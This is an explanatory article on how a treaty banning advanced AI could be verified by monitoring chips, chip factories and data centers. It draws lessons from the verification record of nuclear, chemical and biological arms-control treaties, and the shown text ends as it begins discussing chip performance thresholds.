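# Verifying a ban on advanced AI: how chips, chip factories and data centers could be monitored

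## What would a ban on advanced AI forbid, and why would checking it start with chips?

A ban on advanced AI would be an agreement among states not to build AI systems much more capable than today's. Most of its advocates want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform every human at nearly every cognitive task. They doubt that anyone yet knows how to control such a system, and some of them think that building one would lead to human extinction. Other people might support a ban because they worry about mass unemployment or the power that a very capable AI would give its owner. Experts disagree widely about how large these dangers are. But even if governments agreed about the danger, a country that stopped would take a large risk unless it could tell that its rivals had stopped too.

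Verification is how one party to an agreement gains justified confidence that another is keeping it. Enforcement is whatever prevents or punishes a breach. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference using tax. Legislators write the tax code, employers and the tax office enforce it by withholding tax from wages and pursuing anyone who underpaid, and auditors verify who paid what. For AI, a treaty might set the rule by capping the computation in a training run, a licensing office might enforce it by blocking the sale of certain chips to a buyer, and an inspector might verify compliance by counting the chips in a data center. Good verification does not guarantee good enforcement. If a state announces that it is leaving the agreement and openly starts a forbidden project, inspectors have nothing left to discover, and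 whether the project is stopped depends on how other states respond.

### Training, inference and how to measure them

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are very large collections of numbers (called parameters or weights) that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training sets those numbers. Computers run the network on a great deal of data, score the results, adjust the numbers slightly to improve the score, and repeat this an enormous number of times. Inference is the use of the finished network, for example to answer a question, with the numbers now fixed. Developers usually train a model further after its first long run to make it better at following instructions or solving problems. This is called post-training, and it still counts as training because it changes the parameters.

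The computation used to train a model is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3×10²⁴ (three trillion trillion) FLOP.

An AI chip is a processor built for, or well suited to, the arithmetic of training and running such models. Computing capacity is commonly measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one H100, a data-center chip from the American company Nvidia rated at about 989 trillion operations per second on numbers stored in 16 bits. A newer, faster chip counts as more than one. At its rated speed, a single H100 would need about 96 years to complete DeepSeek-V3's training computation, and 2,000 of them would need two and a half weeks. Real chips run well below their rated speed, so a developer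 needs more of them or more time.

### What the proposals would forbid

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, published a full draft treaty by four of its researchers, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a little less than DeepSeek-V3 took. Runs in a band below that limit would need permission. The developer would have to open its training code and data to the treaty's technical staff before starting. On-site inspectors from the United States and China would both have to approve the run in writing, after checking that it used only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. The technical staff could make exceptions for fields such as medical technology or self-driving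 vehicles, even for runs above the limit.

Existing models would keep running. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft letters would notice little, except that it had stopped improving. Scher and colleagues would cap post-training on old models, because large-scale retraining takes enough computation that authorities could still prevent it. Nobody can now stop people from using the many models whose weights are already public.

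The draft also treats any unauthorized development that breaks the training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. Inspectors can therefore establish a breach by counting operations, without having to argue about motives.

To make the count possible, Scher and colleagues would require any group of AI chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents to be kept in a facility that a state has declared and inspectors can enter. Companies would keep ownership of their large data centers. Owners of smaller groups above the limit might have to move their chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. The draft also restricts some AI research.

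An Executive Council, at first consisting only of the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and each member could veto decisions. Separate articles cover verification and enforcement. Verification would rely on declarations, inspections, satellites and whistleblowers. Enforcement would follow through sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware. Scher and colleagues think the halt might have to last for decades. They concede that the world would give up useful AI capabilities, that the United States would give up its lead, and that inspections might leak secrets. They also concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

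Other proposals set different limits. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) calls for hard caps on both the computation used to train a model and the speed at which anyone may run it. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2024) combines national licensing with new international institutions, and aims to prevent superintelligence for twenty years. Miotti had earlier written *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a "Compute Pause Button", which would stop training above a ceiling by restricting access to the necessary hardware. The proposals agree far more on the method than on where to set the ceiling. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the ceilings, which range from MIRI's 10²⁴ FLOP to 10²⁷, a thousand times higher.

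Support for a ban has spread beyond specialists. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, released its one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports building it. Signers include Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The statement later reached 71,390 signatures. It does not cover how to check compliance.

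Some people who worry about superintelligence would rather slow it down than ban it. Axios's *First look* (2026) describes a plan by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher Thomas Larsen and four co-authors to spread its development over many years, perhaps a decade, instead of the single year they now expect. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that a state needs largely the same machinery to slow or steer AI development as to halt it. Either way, it has to know who is training which AI systems, at home and abroad.

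### Why chips, and not code, data or ideas

A developer needs computation, data and good algorithms, and the product is a file of weights. A treaty could in principle limit any of these. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and Belfield, 2024) made an early and much-cited case for limiting computation. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *What Role Can Compute Play in AI Governance?* summarizes that case in four properties. Large-scale computing hardware is detectable (outsiders can find it), excludable (governments can keep it from people) and quantifiable, and its supply chain is highly concentrated.

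The alternatives lack most of these properties. Aguirre points out that software costs almost nothing to copy, crosses borders easily and can be changed instantly. According to Barnett, the weights of the top open models come to around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive that anyone can buy. A state that deleted a dangerous model therefore could not prove to a rival that no copy survived, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Training data pose the same problem because they are also files. Ideas are even harder to monitor because people carry them in their heads. The MIRI draft includes interviews with researchers and protections for whistleblowers as ways to police research, but nobody can take an inventory of what researchers know.

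Advanced AI chips are physical objects that are hard to hide in large numbers. An H100 cost around $30,000 in mid-2025 and draws about as much power as an average American home, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). On those figures, 100,000 of them would cost $3 billion and use as much electricity as 100,000 homes, and the operator would have to remove the resulting heat. Few firms can make these chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and every factory that makes such processors depends on lithography machines from one Dutch company, ASML. A treaty aimed at these chips would also leave most people's computers unaffected. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft treaty puts the H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer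 PC hardware, and hardly any individuals own more than a handful of H100s.

Chips are useful to a treaty because training needs them by the thousand. Barnett estimates that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and can then run on only a few. Because of this difference, the proposals try to act before a dangerous model exists, when inspectors can focus on large sites. Once it exists, stopping people from using it would mean watching any room that could hold a few chips.

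The same gap explains why the MIRI draft can let old models run, as long as using them does not speed the way to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues judged, as of August 2025, that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to do that. This judgment may not hold as models improve. A model that could do AI research by itself might find better algorithms while running on permitted chips, with no forbidden training run for anyone to detect. A year later, Barnett lists the companies' race to automate such research among the trends that could leave governments without the option of restraint.

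People fear what advanced AI could do, and Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit capabilities directly. But no one can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it, and Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests on a finished model cover only dangers that somebody has thought of. Another reason to count computation, then, is that it can at least be estimated in advance. It is still an indirect measure, which Aguirre describes as a proxy for capability, itself a proxy for risk.

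Checking chips works only while advanced AI needs a great deal of computation, and that need is shrinking. Barnett reports estimates that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by somewhere between 3 and 60 times a year. At the low end, a job that takes 100,000 chips now would take about 3,700 in three years. At the high end, it would take less than one. The range is too wide to show much about how long a treaty would remain effective, but even the low end is worrying. A new kind of AI that needed little hardware from the start would be worse, since inspectors might get no warning. Advocates accept these problems. Aguirre acknowledges that the amount of computation might become largely irrelevant, and Scher and colleagues restrict research because a limit on hardware would otherwise become less effective over time. They claim that chips are the best thing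 to check now, and that the case for checking them weakens with every year of delay.

### Three tasks

Koopmanschap and Barten reduce the checking to one principle, that any capacity large enough to violate the agreement must be under control. This principle leads to three tasks, which match a grouping already in the MIRI draft.

Authorities have to find existing AI chips and monitor them, which succeeds only if no group of chips large enough for a violation stays hidden. They have to track new chips from the factory so that all of them end up in monitored data centers. They also have to make sure that nobody uses the monitored chips for forbidden work, which requires, among other things, distinguishing between training a new model and running an existing one.

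Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, so old chips matter even if new production will soon make them a small share of the total. If 100,000 chips are enough for a forbidden run, it makes no difference whether they are a tenth of the world's stock or a hundredth. Monitoring new chips also helps the search for hidden ones. Once no new chip can slip away between the factory and the data center, the number of hidden chips stops growing, and the authorities do not have to start the search again every year.

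Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips would be the first task to fail as the computation needed for a violation falls. The other two tasks concern known chips, whereas a searcher has to find a building that may look like any other. If the search failed, it would undermine the other tasks, because inspectors would be monitoring only the hardware that its owners chose to show them. Yet when Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposals by task, they found that most of the attention had gone to preventing the misuse of monitored chips.

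### When the suspect is a state

Checking a ban looks manageable inside a country whose government wants to comply. Officials can order owners to report their chips, go through sales records, question the technicians who build data centers, and send in the police. But a foreign rival who suspects that the government itself is cheating cannot use any of these powers.

The United States and China would be in this position. They are the two centers of advanced AI development, so an agreement that left out either one would achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They also expect each government to assume that the other is hiding chips. An honest state would then have to prove that it had no hidden chips anywhere on its territory, including at the military and intelligence sites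 where it least wants inspectors. Barnett likewise argues that a state with no secret research program may be unable to prove it without opening classified facilities.

Aguirre is more optimistic, arguing that because so few companies make the hardware, checking would need the cooperation of only a handful of them, with limits built into the chips and no intrusive surveillance. That could work well for a private firm that wants to stay within the law, but it is much less convincing for a government. Scher and colleagues reply to plans of this kind that the remote checks are immature and that a chip's owner could decline to install the necessary update, so somebody has to know where the chips are and be able to reach them. Aguirre also does not address the fact that these companies are mostly in the United States or countries friendly to it, so assurances from Nvidia would count for more in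 Washington than in Beijing.

The MIRI draft therefore has the United States and China each run its own verification effort, with full access to everything that the treaty's technical staff collect. Its provisions for surprise visits are weaker, because inspecting a suspected site requires the consensus of the Executive Council. While the Council has only two members, either could block an inspection on its own soil. The other side would learn something from a refusal, but not what was in the building.

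Koopmanschap and Barten assume that each country's domestic controls work, and do not ask how the other country would know. The history of arms control gives more guidance on this question. Barnett cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep mutual distrust.

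## What have earlier arms treaties managed to verify?

In the century of arms control that includes the START treaties, rivals checked some agreements well and could not check others at all. In several cases inspectors confirmed everything a government had declared but missed what it had left out. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews the nuclear part of this record, covering promises not to acquire nuclear weapons, American and Soviet limits on missiles and bombers, and bans on nuclear tests. Baker concludes that in each of these areas the strongest widely used system of checks has had no known major failure, although weaker earlier systems did fail. The hardest cases for that finding are a Russian missile and Iran's uranium. Syria's chemical weapons lay outside the study, but they show whether the finding extends beyond nuclear arms.

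### Warships listed by name

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. It settled who had what by naming the battleships that each navy could keep. Navies had to scrap most of the others within eighteen months. A government replacing an old ship had to tell the other four the date it laid the new ship's keel, and the ship's planned weight and main dimensions.

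The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 provided for no inspectors. Governments relied on naval attachés (officers posted to embassies), newspapers and each other's published budgets. This worked for counting battleships, because building one took years in a shipyard that many people could see. Weight was harder to judge by looking. The treaty capped cruisers at 10,000 tons, but Italy and Japan both built cruisers well above the cap. In 1936 an explosion damaged the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* off Tangier, and British dockyard staff discovered that it was too heavy when it went to Gibraltar for repairs. Japan had already given notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

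### Missiles, from satellites to factory gates

The first American and Soviet limits on long-range missiles, agreed in 1972, had no inspectors. The Soviet Union refused inspections because it feared spying. Instead, each side monitored the other with its own satellites and other sensors, known as national technical means, and promised not to interfere with the other's. The limits covered things that satellites could see, such as missile silos, which are large, fixed, concrete-lined holes. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where a companion treaty on missile defenses did not allow one, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the breach. But satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried or what was inside a building.

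Later treaties allowed on-site inspections. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Each side declared where its missiles were, and inspectors visited those sites and watched crews destroy the missiles, more than 2,600 in all. Because the ban was total, even one missile was a violation, so inspectors never had to check whether a country had exceeded a limit.

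A factory at Votkinsk in Russia needed a different kind of check because it had made the banned SS-20 missile and went on making a legal long-range missile whose first stage looked much the same. Thirty monitors lived near the site and watched its gates, without the right to go inside. Negotiators named this method perimeter portal continuous monitoring. A fence with sensors or cameras surrounded the site, and anything big enough to hold a banned missile could leave only through a few gates, with advance notice. The monitors measured or weighed what came out, and X-rayed it if they were still unsure. Soviet monitors did the same at a plant in Utah. The method protected the secrets of the production line, but it was expensive, and the negotiators of New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range weapons, dropped it, reportedly for that reason and because it was not very useful.

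START I (1991) and New START limited long-range weapons without banning them, so inspectors had to count weapons. Each side told the other where all its missiles and bombers were, reported changes, and used serial numbers to make substitution harder. Baker explains that such detailed lists make false reports easier to detect. If Russia reports the number of missiles at each base, a visit to one base can show that the report is false, whereas the United States would need to know about many of Russia's missile bases to disprove a false total.

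Inspectors had a yearly limit of 10 to 28 visits, depending on the treaty, and chose which bases to visit at short notice. They mostly counted and measured. Before they counted the warheads on a missile, the host's crew put soft covers over them, which hid the design but left the number visible. Inspectors went only to declared sites, and each side relied on its own satellites and spies to find secret ones.

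Nobody has shown that either side ever kept far more weapons than START I or New START allowed. This is limited evidence that verification works, because a system that has faced no serious attempt at cheating has not been tested much. In the one serious accusation in this group of treaties, the United States said in 2014 that Russia had tested a ground-launched cruise missile with a range forbidden by the INF Treaty. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. Baker tentatively counts this as adequate detection. On Baker's reading of American statements, the accusation came about five years after development began and about two years before testing ended. By 2019 Russia had deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles, less than a fifteenth of the Soviet Union's old intermediate-range force.

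This is a fair defense of American intelligence, but it is little evidence about inspections. The INF Treaty's inspections lasted only thirteen years and ended in 2001, so nobody was monitoring the gates at Votkinsk under that treaty when Russia tested the missile. Detecting the violation also did not bring Russia back into compliance.

New START has also ended. The pandemic stopped its inspections in 2020, Russia suspended its participation in 2023 during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. It had limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. But in October, Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!* described Moscow and Washington as having no arms control treaty, no unwritten understanding and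 no talks on a new agreement, for the first time since the 1970s.

Russia had offered to keep the warhead limits for another year if the United States did the same. Kommersant attributes Washington's lack of interest to China's growing arsenal, which is also why the Americans want China in any new agreement. *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that the three countries' leaders met in Shenzhen in November and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks. Their agreement is a statement of intent and sets no limits to verify. China has never accepted inspections of its nuclear forces under a treaty like START.

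### How nuclear safeguards work

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, recognizes five nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and they let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna check. The agency's checks, known as safeguards, must cover technology that also has lawful uses. Centrifuges that raise the share of one kind of atom, uranium-235, in uranium to make reactor fuel can also raise it enough for a bomb. Reactors also produce plutonium, the other main bomb material.

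The IAEA concentrates on uranium and plutonium because getting enough of them in the right form is the hardest step in making a bomb. Both are fairly rare and emit radiation, which makes them easier to track than most things.

**Declaration.** A state tells the agency which facilities hold nuclear material and how much each holds, and gives it the buildings' designs. Inspectors compare the floor plans with the actual buildings during and after construction, and sometimes use equipment that can detect hidden rooms.

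**Material accountancy.** The agency then checks the books, much as an auditor would check a warehouse. In its 2022 glossary the IAEA gives the equation for each area of a facility:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the stock at the beginning of the period, X is everything added, Y is everything removed, PE is the stock the operator finds at the end, and MUF is the material unaccounted for. If a plant starts with 1,000 kilograms, receives 200 and ships 150, it should have 1,050. If the operator finds 1,047, the MUF is 3 kilograms.

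When inspectors can count items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the count should match the records exactly, and any difference needs an explanation. Powders and liquids are harder to account for, because some material sticks in pipes and filters and every measurement has an error. At a plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) expects an uncertainty of about 1 percent. If the plant handled 800 kilograms of plutonium between stocktakings, the uncertainty would be 8 kilograms, which the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. The accounts alone could not rule out a loss of that size. A treaty that counted AI chips would avoid this problem, because chips are separate items.

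Inspectors cannot measure everything, so they choose containers at random. Suppose a store holds 1,000 cans of nuclear material, and a cheat must empty 10 of them to get enough for a bomb. Inspectors have to check about 205 cans to have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one empty can. If the cheat instead takes a tenth of the contents from each of 100 cans, checking 22 cans gives the same chance of picking one that has been tampered with, but inspectors need better instruments to detect the loss because every can is still nearly full. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) therefore makes quick, rough measurements of many containers and precise ones of a few. In its 2001 glossary, the IAEA calls 90 percent a high probability of detection and 20 percent a low one, and it uses both when planning inspections.

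**Seals and cameras.** Between visits, the agency has to know that nobody has touched the material it already measured. Inspectors close containers with seals that reveal tampering, and some seals electronically record every opening. Cameras record the area around the material, and in some plants unattended instruments count fuel as it moves. If the seal is intact and the recordings show nothing unusual, inspectors continue to rely on the earlier measurement. If a seal is broken, they measure the material again, but they don't assume theft, because seals can break by accident.

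The IAEA also needs to know how much missing material matters and how quickly it must notice the loss. It measures the amount against a "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacturing. To judge how quickly it must notice, it estimates how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb if everything else were ready. Its timeliness goals, set out in its 2001 glossary, are meant to catch a sudden diversion of material.

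| Material | Significant quantity | Time needed to make metal bomb parts | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from most other forms | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20 percent uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from most other forms | One month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 months | Three months |
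| Uranium below 20 percent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

These goals apply to states that the agency has not yet cleared of secret nuclear work, and it may allow more time for other states. The goals are not very strict, since a state that already had bomb-grade metal could finish the parts for a bomb in ten days, well under the one month that the goal allows. Baker also reports critics who say that a bomb needs only between an eighth and a half of the official quantities, and that modern enrichment has become too fast for the old inspection schedule.

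When the International Atomic Energy Agency finds a discrepancy, it asks the state for an explanation, repeats measurements and may request extra access. If it still cannot verify that the state is complying, it can report this to the United Nations Security Council without proof that anyone diverted nuclear material. Governments then decide how to respond.

The record at declared facilities is very good. Baker found no state that had tried, in about fifty years, to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under these safeguards. But states that wanted a bomb could instead build facilities they did not declare.

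### What Iraq hid

Iraq was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors regularly visited its declared reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found that the nuclear material there matched the records. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly enriching uranium, partly in buildings that the inspectors had no routine right to enter.

The program was discovered because Iraq lost the Gulf War of 1991, after which the Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers than they had anywhere else. That June a team photographed trucks carrying away large magnets for enriching uranium while Iraqi soldiers fired into the air. Baker judges that Iraq had nearly made nuclear weapons. After invading Kuwait, the Iraqi government had also planned to take uranium from a reactor under safeguards. It dropped the plan only because bombing destroyed other equipment it needed.

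The safeguards had worked as intended. Their designers focused them on declared material because they expected intelligence agencies to notice any secret plant and thought most countries could not build a complete set of nuclear facilities by themselves. The agency could ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but in practice it first needed credible evidence of a violation. Under these rules, it also missed secret facilities in Iran, Libya and Syria.

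In 1993 the IAEA started a reform program called Programme 93+2. Some of its measures needed no new agreement. For example, inspectors began wiping surfaces with clean cotton cloth at sites they could already visit. Handling uranium leaves particles behind, and laboratories can examine single particles a thousandth of a millimeter across, so the samples can reveal work that a state never declared.

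Other measures required each state's consent, and these became the Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that accepts it must tell the agency about uranium mines, centrifuge manufacturing, nuclear research without nuclear material, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice. They can also ask to take samples anywhere else in the country, but a government that cannot provide access may offer an alternative, such as sampling at a neighboring site.

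With the protocol in force, the agency can draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that all nuclear material in a country is in peaceful use, including any the country might have hidden. This takes time, and for 2021 the agency had not finished evaluating possible undeclared activities in 60 of the 132 states that had both kinds of agreement.

Inspectors also need to know where to look, and they mostly learn this from others. Baker examined the four countries where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared facilities. The agency's own routine work was not the main reason for any of these investigations. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the tips came mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq the inspectors had special postwar powers.

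According to Baker, the Additional Protocol is the system with no known major failure in this area, but it is nearly untested because no state is known to have built a secret enrichment or reprocessing plant while under it. The protocol may have deterred states from doing so. States with something to hide may also have avoided signing, since signing is voluntary.

The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, but according to Nuclear Engineering International, its conclusions in the five recognized nuclear powers cover only selected facilities, and these states can withdraw material from safeguards. The United States and China, whose consent matters most for a ban on advanced AI, have therefore never submitted their whole nuclear programs to this system.

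### Iran without inspectors

Iran applied the Additional Protocol for several years, until early 2021. During that time inspectors used it to take samples at three suspected sites and found uranium particles that Iran struggled to explain. This supports Baker's finding, although the inspectors never established exactly what had happened at the sites.

In June 2025 Israel, joined by the United States, bombed Iranian nuclear sites during a twelve-day war, and the agency has had no access to the key facilities since. Another war began on 28 February 2026. In October the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council that Iran was legally obliged to grant access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September but have not been able to see anything else. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take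 ‘steps’ towards inspections* describes a November report in which the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material. The agency's board had already referred Iran to the Security Council, the first such referral in twenty years.

Before the strikes, Iran had about 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent. This contained roughly 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency aims to detect a diversion of such material within a month, but by December 2026 it had been unable to check the stock for almost eighteen months. Outlook India's *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran* reports that Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan in June 2025 but never let inspectors visit, so the agency does not know exactly where it is. Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring under the threat of more attacks.

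The inspectors' absence from Iran is public knowledge, so nobody was deceived in the way that Iraq deceived the IAEA. Baker's finding still holds if a major failure means a violation that inspectors should have caught and did not. It is less reassuring about where Iran's uranium is now, because the accounts of it were accurate until June 2025 but do not cover what happened afterwards.

### Chemical weapons and the trouble with Syria

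The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997 and has its own inspectors, who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Members declare their weapons and the plants that made them, then destroy both while inspectors watch. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its stockpile. By then the OPCW had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared, more than 70,000 tonnes of chemicals in total.

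The convention also covers ordinary industry, because many ingredients of chemical weapons have lawful uses. One chemical used to make mustard gas, for example, is also used in some inks. Negotiators sorted chemicals into lists by how dangerous and how commercially useful they are. Companies that handle more than a set amount report what they make, and the OPCW inspects a couple of hundred plants a year to check the reports and look for forbidden production. Companies have operated under these routine inspections for decades.

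The Chemical Weapons Convention has a much stronger tool for secret sites, the challenge inspection. Any member can demand one anywhere on another member's territory, and only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop it. The host may cover sensitive equipment and negotiate over what inspectors see, but it cannot refuse to let them in. Under the MIRI draft, that treaty's own council would instead have to approve an inspection before it could start. Yet no member of the convention has ever demanded a challenge inspection. Diplomats usually say that members fear finding nothing and facing a demand in return.

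Syria joined the convention in September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack killed many people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which an international operation shipped out and destroyed. It also declared 26 locations, according to Associated Press (2026). Inspectors soon noticed gaps in the declaration and asked about them for more than a decade, and the OPCW refused to call it accurate and complete. According to Abdulghany's *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?*, inspectors had long suspected that the declaration was false but could not prove it with physical evidence. OPCW investigators also found that Syrian forces had used sarin and chlorine.

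Bashar al-Assad lost power in December 2024, and in May 2026 inspectors working with the new government's help found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Some were of the type used in the Ghouta attack, according to UN Geneva (2026). In June Syria added a production plant and two storage sites to its declaration. According to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*, 19 of 26 questions about the original declaration are still open. Even Syria's own envoy to the OPCW told Arms Control Today that he does not expect a completely accurate declaration (*New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*). In November the OPCW announced that it had found more suspicious equipment.

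The Syrian case is a partial failure. Inspectors correctly judged Syria's declaration to be false and confirmed the destruction of a large arsenal. But they did not find the hidden weapons for over twelve years, even though every member had one of the strongest inspection rights in any treaty.

### Biological weapons and nuclear tests

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons but has no inspectors or verification system. A member that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where the permanent members have a veto. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its secret program, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the program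 from scientists who began defecting in 1989, and the Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992. Negotiators worked on a verification protocol through the 1990s, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Verification is difficult partly because a laboratory can use the same equipment for vaccines and for weapons, and because a dangerous stock can be grown from a single vial.

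Bans on nuclear tests are easier to check because a nuclear explosion has effects far beyond the country that sets it off. A 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. It left out underground tests, partly because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections to allow. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would ban all tests, but it has not entered into force because several countries that must ratify it first have not done so.

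The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not in force, but its sensor network is already operating. About 300 stations around the world measure vibrations in the ground, sound waves in the oceans, low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles. Waves from an explosion reach different stations at different times, and analysts use the differences to work out where it happened. If a station collects radioactive particles, analysts can run a model of the winds backwards to estimate where they came from. The network detected all six of North Korea's announced tests. This monitoring cost about $100 million in 2020, compared with roughly $150 million for all IAEA safeguards in 2022.

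The planners designed the network to detect explosions of about one kiloton, a small fraction of the Hiroshima bomb's yield, and in many places it can detect smaller ones. Very small tests could still escape it. In 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia had probably carried out some, which Russia denied. Experts also still disagree about whether a flash that an American satellite recorded over the southern oceans in 1979, long before the network existed, was a nuclear test. Baker found no clear violation of a test ban in force.

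### Where checking worked

How well a treaty could be verified depended a good deal on the size, number and appearance of what it limited. Foreign navies could track battleships, and satellites could count silos, but someone had to get close to weigh a cruiser or count the warheads inside a missile. Uranium and plutonium can be spread across many small quantities, but they are so distinctive that even a speck of dust can reveal what happened in a building. Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI. Biological agents are the hardest to monitor because they are tiny, easy to grow and common in legitimate laboratories.

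Inspectors also needed a starting inventory that they could trust. If a state never declares some of its material, that material is missing from both the opening and closing stock, so the accounts still balance. The IAEA caught this problem early in North Korea, where its first inspections showed that the country had processed more plutonium than it claimed. Before the two sides exchanged lists under START, they had spent decades watching each other's missiles from space, so submitting a false list would have been a considerable risk. The OPCW had no comparable knowledge of Syria's chemical weapons stock in 2013.

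Inspectors have seldom had access to undeclared sites when they most needed it. They got it in Iraq after a military defeat and in Syria after a change of government. The Additional Protocol gives them a form of this access in peacetime, and in Iran it led to the discovery of the uranium particles. But someone first had to suggest the location, and Iran had to let the inspectors in.

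## Which chips would be legal?

An inventory needs a definition of what to count. Nuclear inspectors have a natural one, since an atom either is uranium-235 or is not, but no such physical difference separates AI chips from other advanced chips. Negotiators would have to choose a definition, and their choice would determine who has to admit inspectors.

### Relatives of the AI chip

Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers and adding up the results. Graphics processors (GPUs) are good at this because drawing a video game also requires repeating a simple calculation for millions of pixels at once, and Nvidia's AI chips descend from its gaming cards. Scientists use the same kind of chip to simulate weather and molecules. Phones use small units for the same arithmetic to sort photos and recognize speech, and cars use larger ones to interpret camera images.

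The chips in AI data centers differ from these mostly in degree. They do more arithmetic per second, hold more data in high-bandwidth memory (memory stacked right beside the processor) and exchange data faster with neighboring chips. Scher and colleagues think that anyone monitoring a factory today could easily tell AI chips from phone chips by their large memory and specialized arithmetic units. They also concede that there is no clear boundary between the two. Today's products are very different, but a designer could build something in between.

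The draft treaty defines AI chips as chips designed primarily for AI. The term may also include other hardware that people can effectively repurpose, which arguably covers gaming cards. The draft leaves the exact wording to a future annex and relies instead on numerical thresholds, as American law does.

### A limit on each chip

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, began to restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Its list names many kinds of processor, from graphics chips to chips for vision and text, and then uses two measures to decide which of them need an export license. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula for the main one, total processing performance:

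TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

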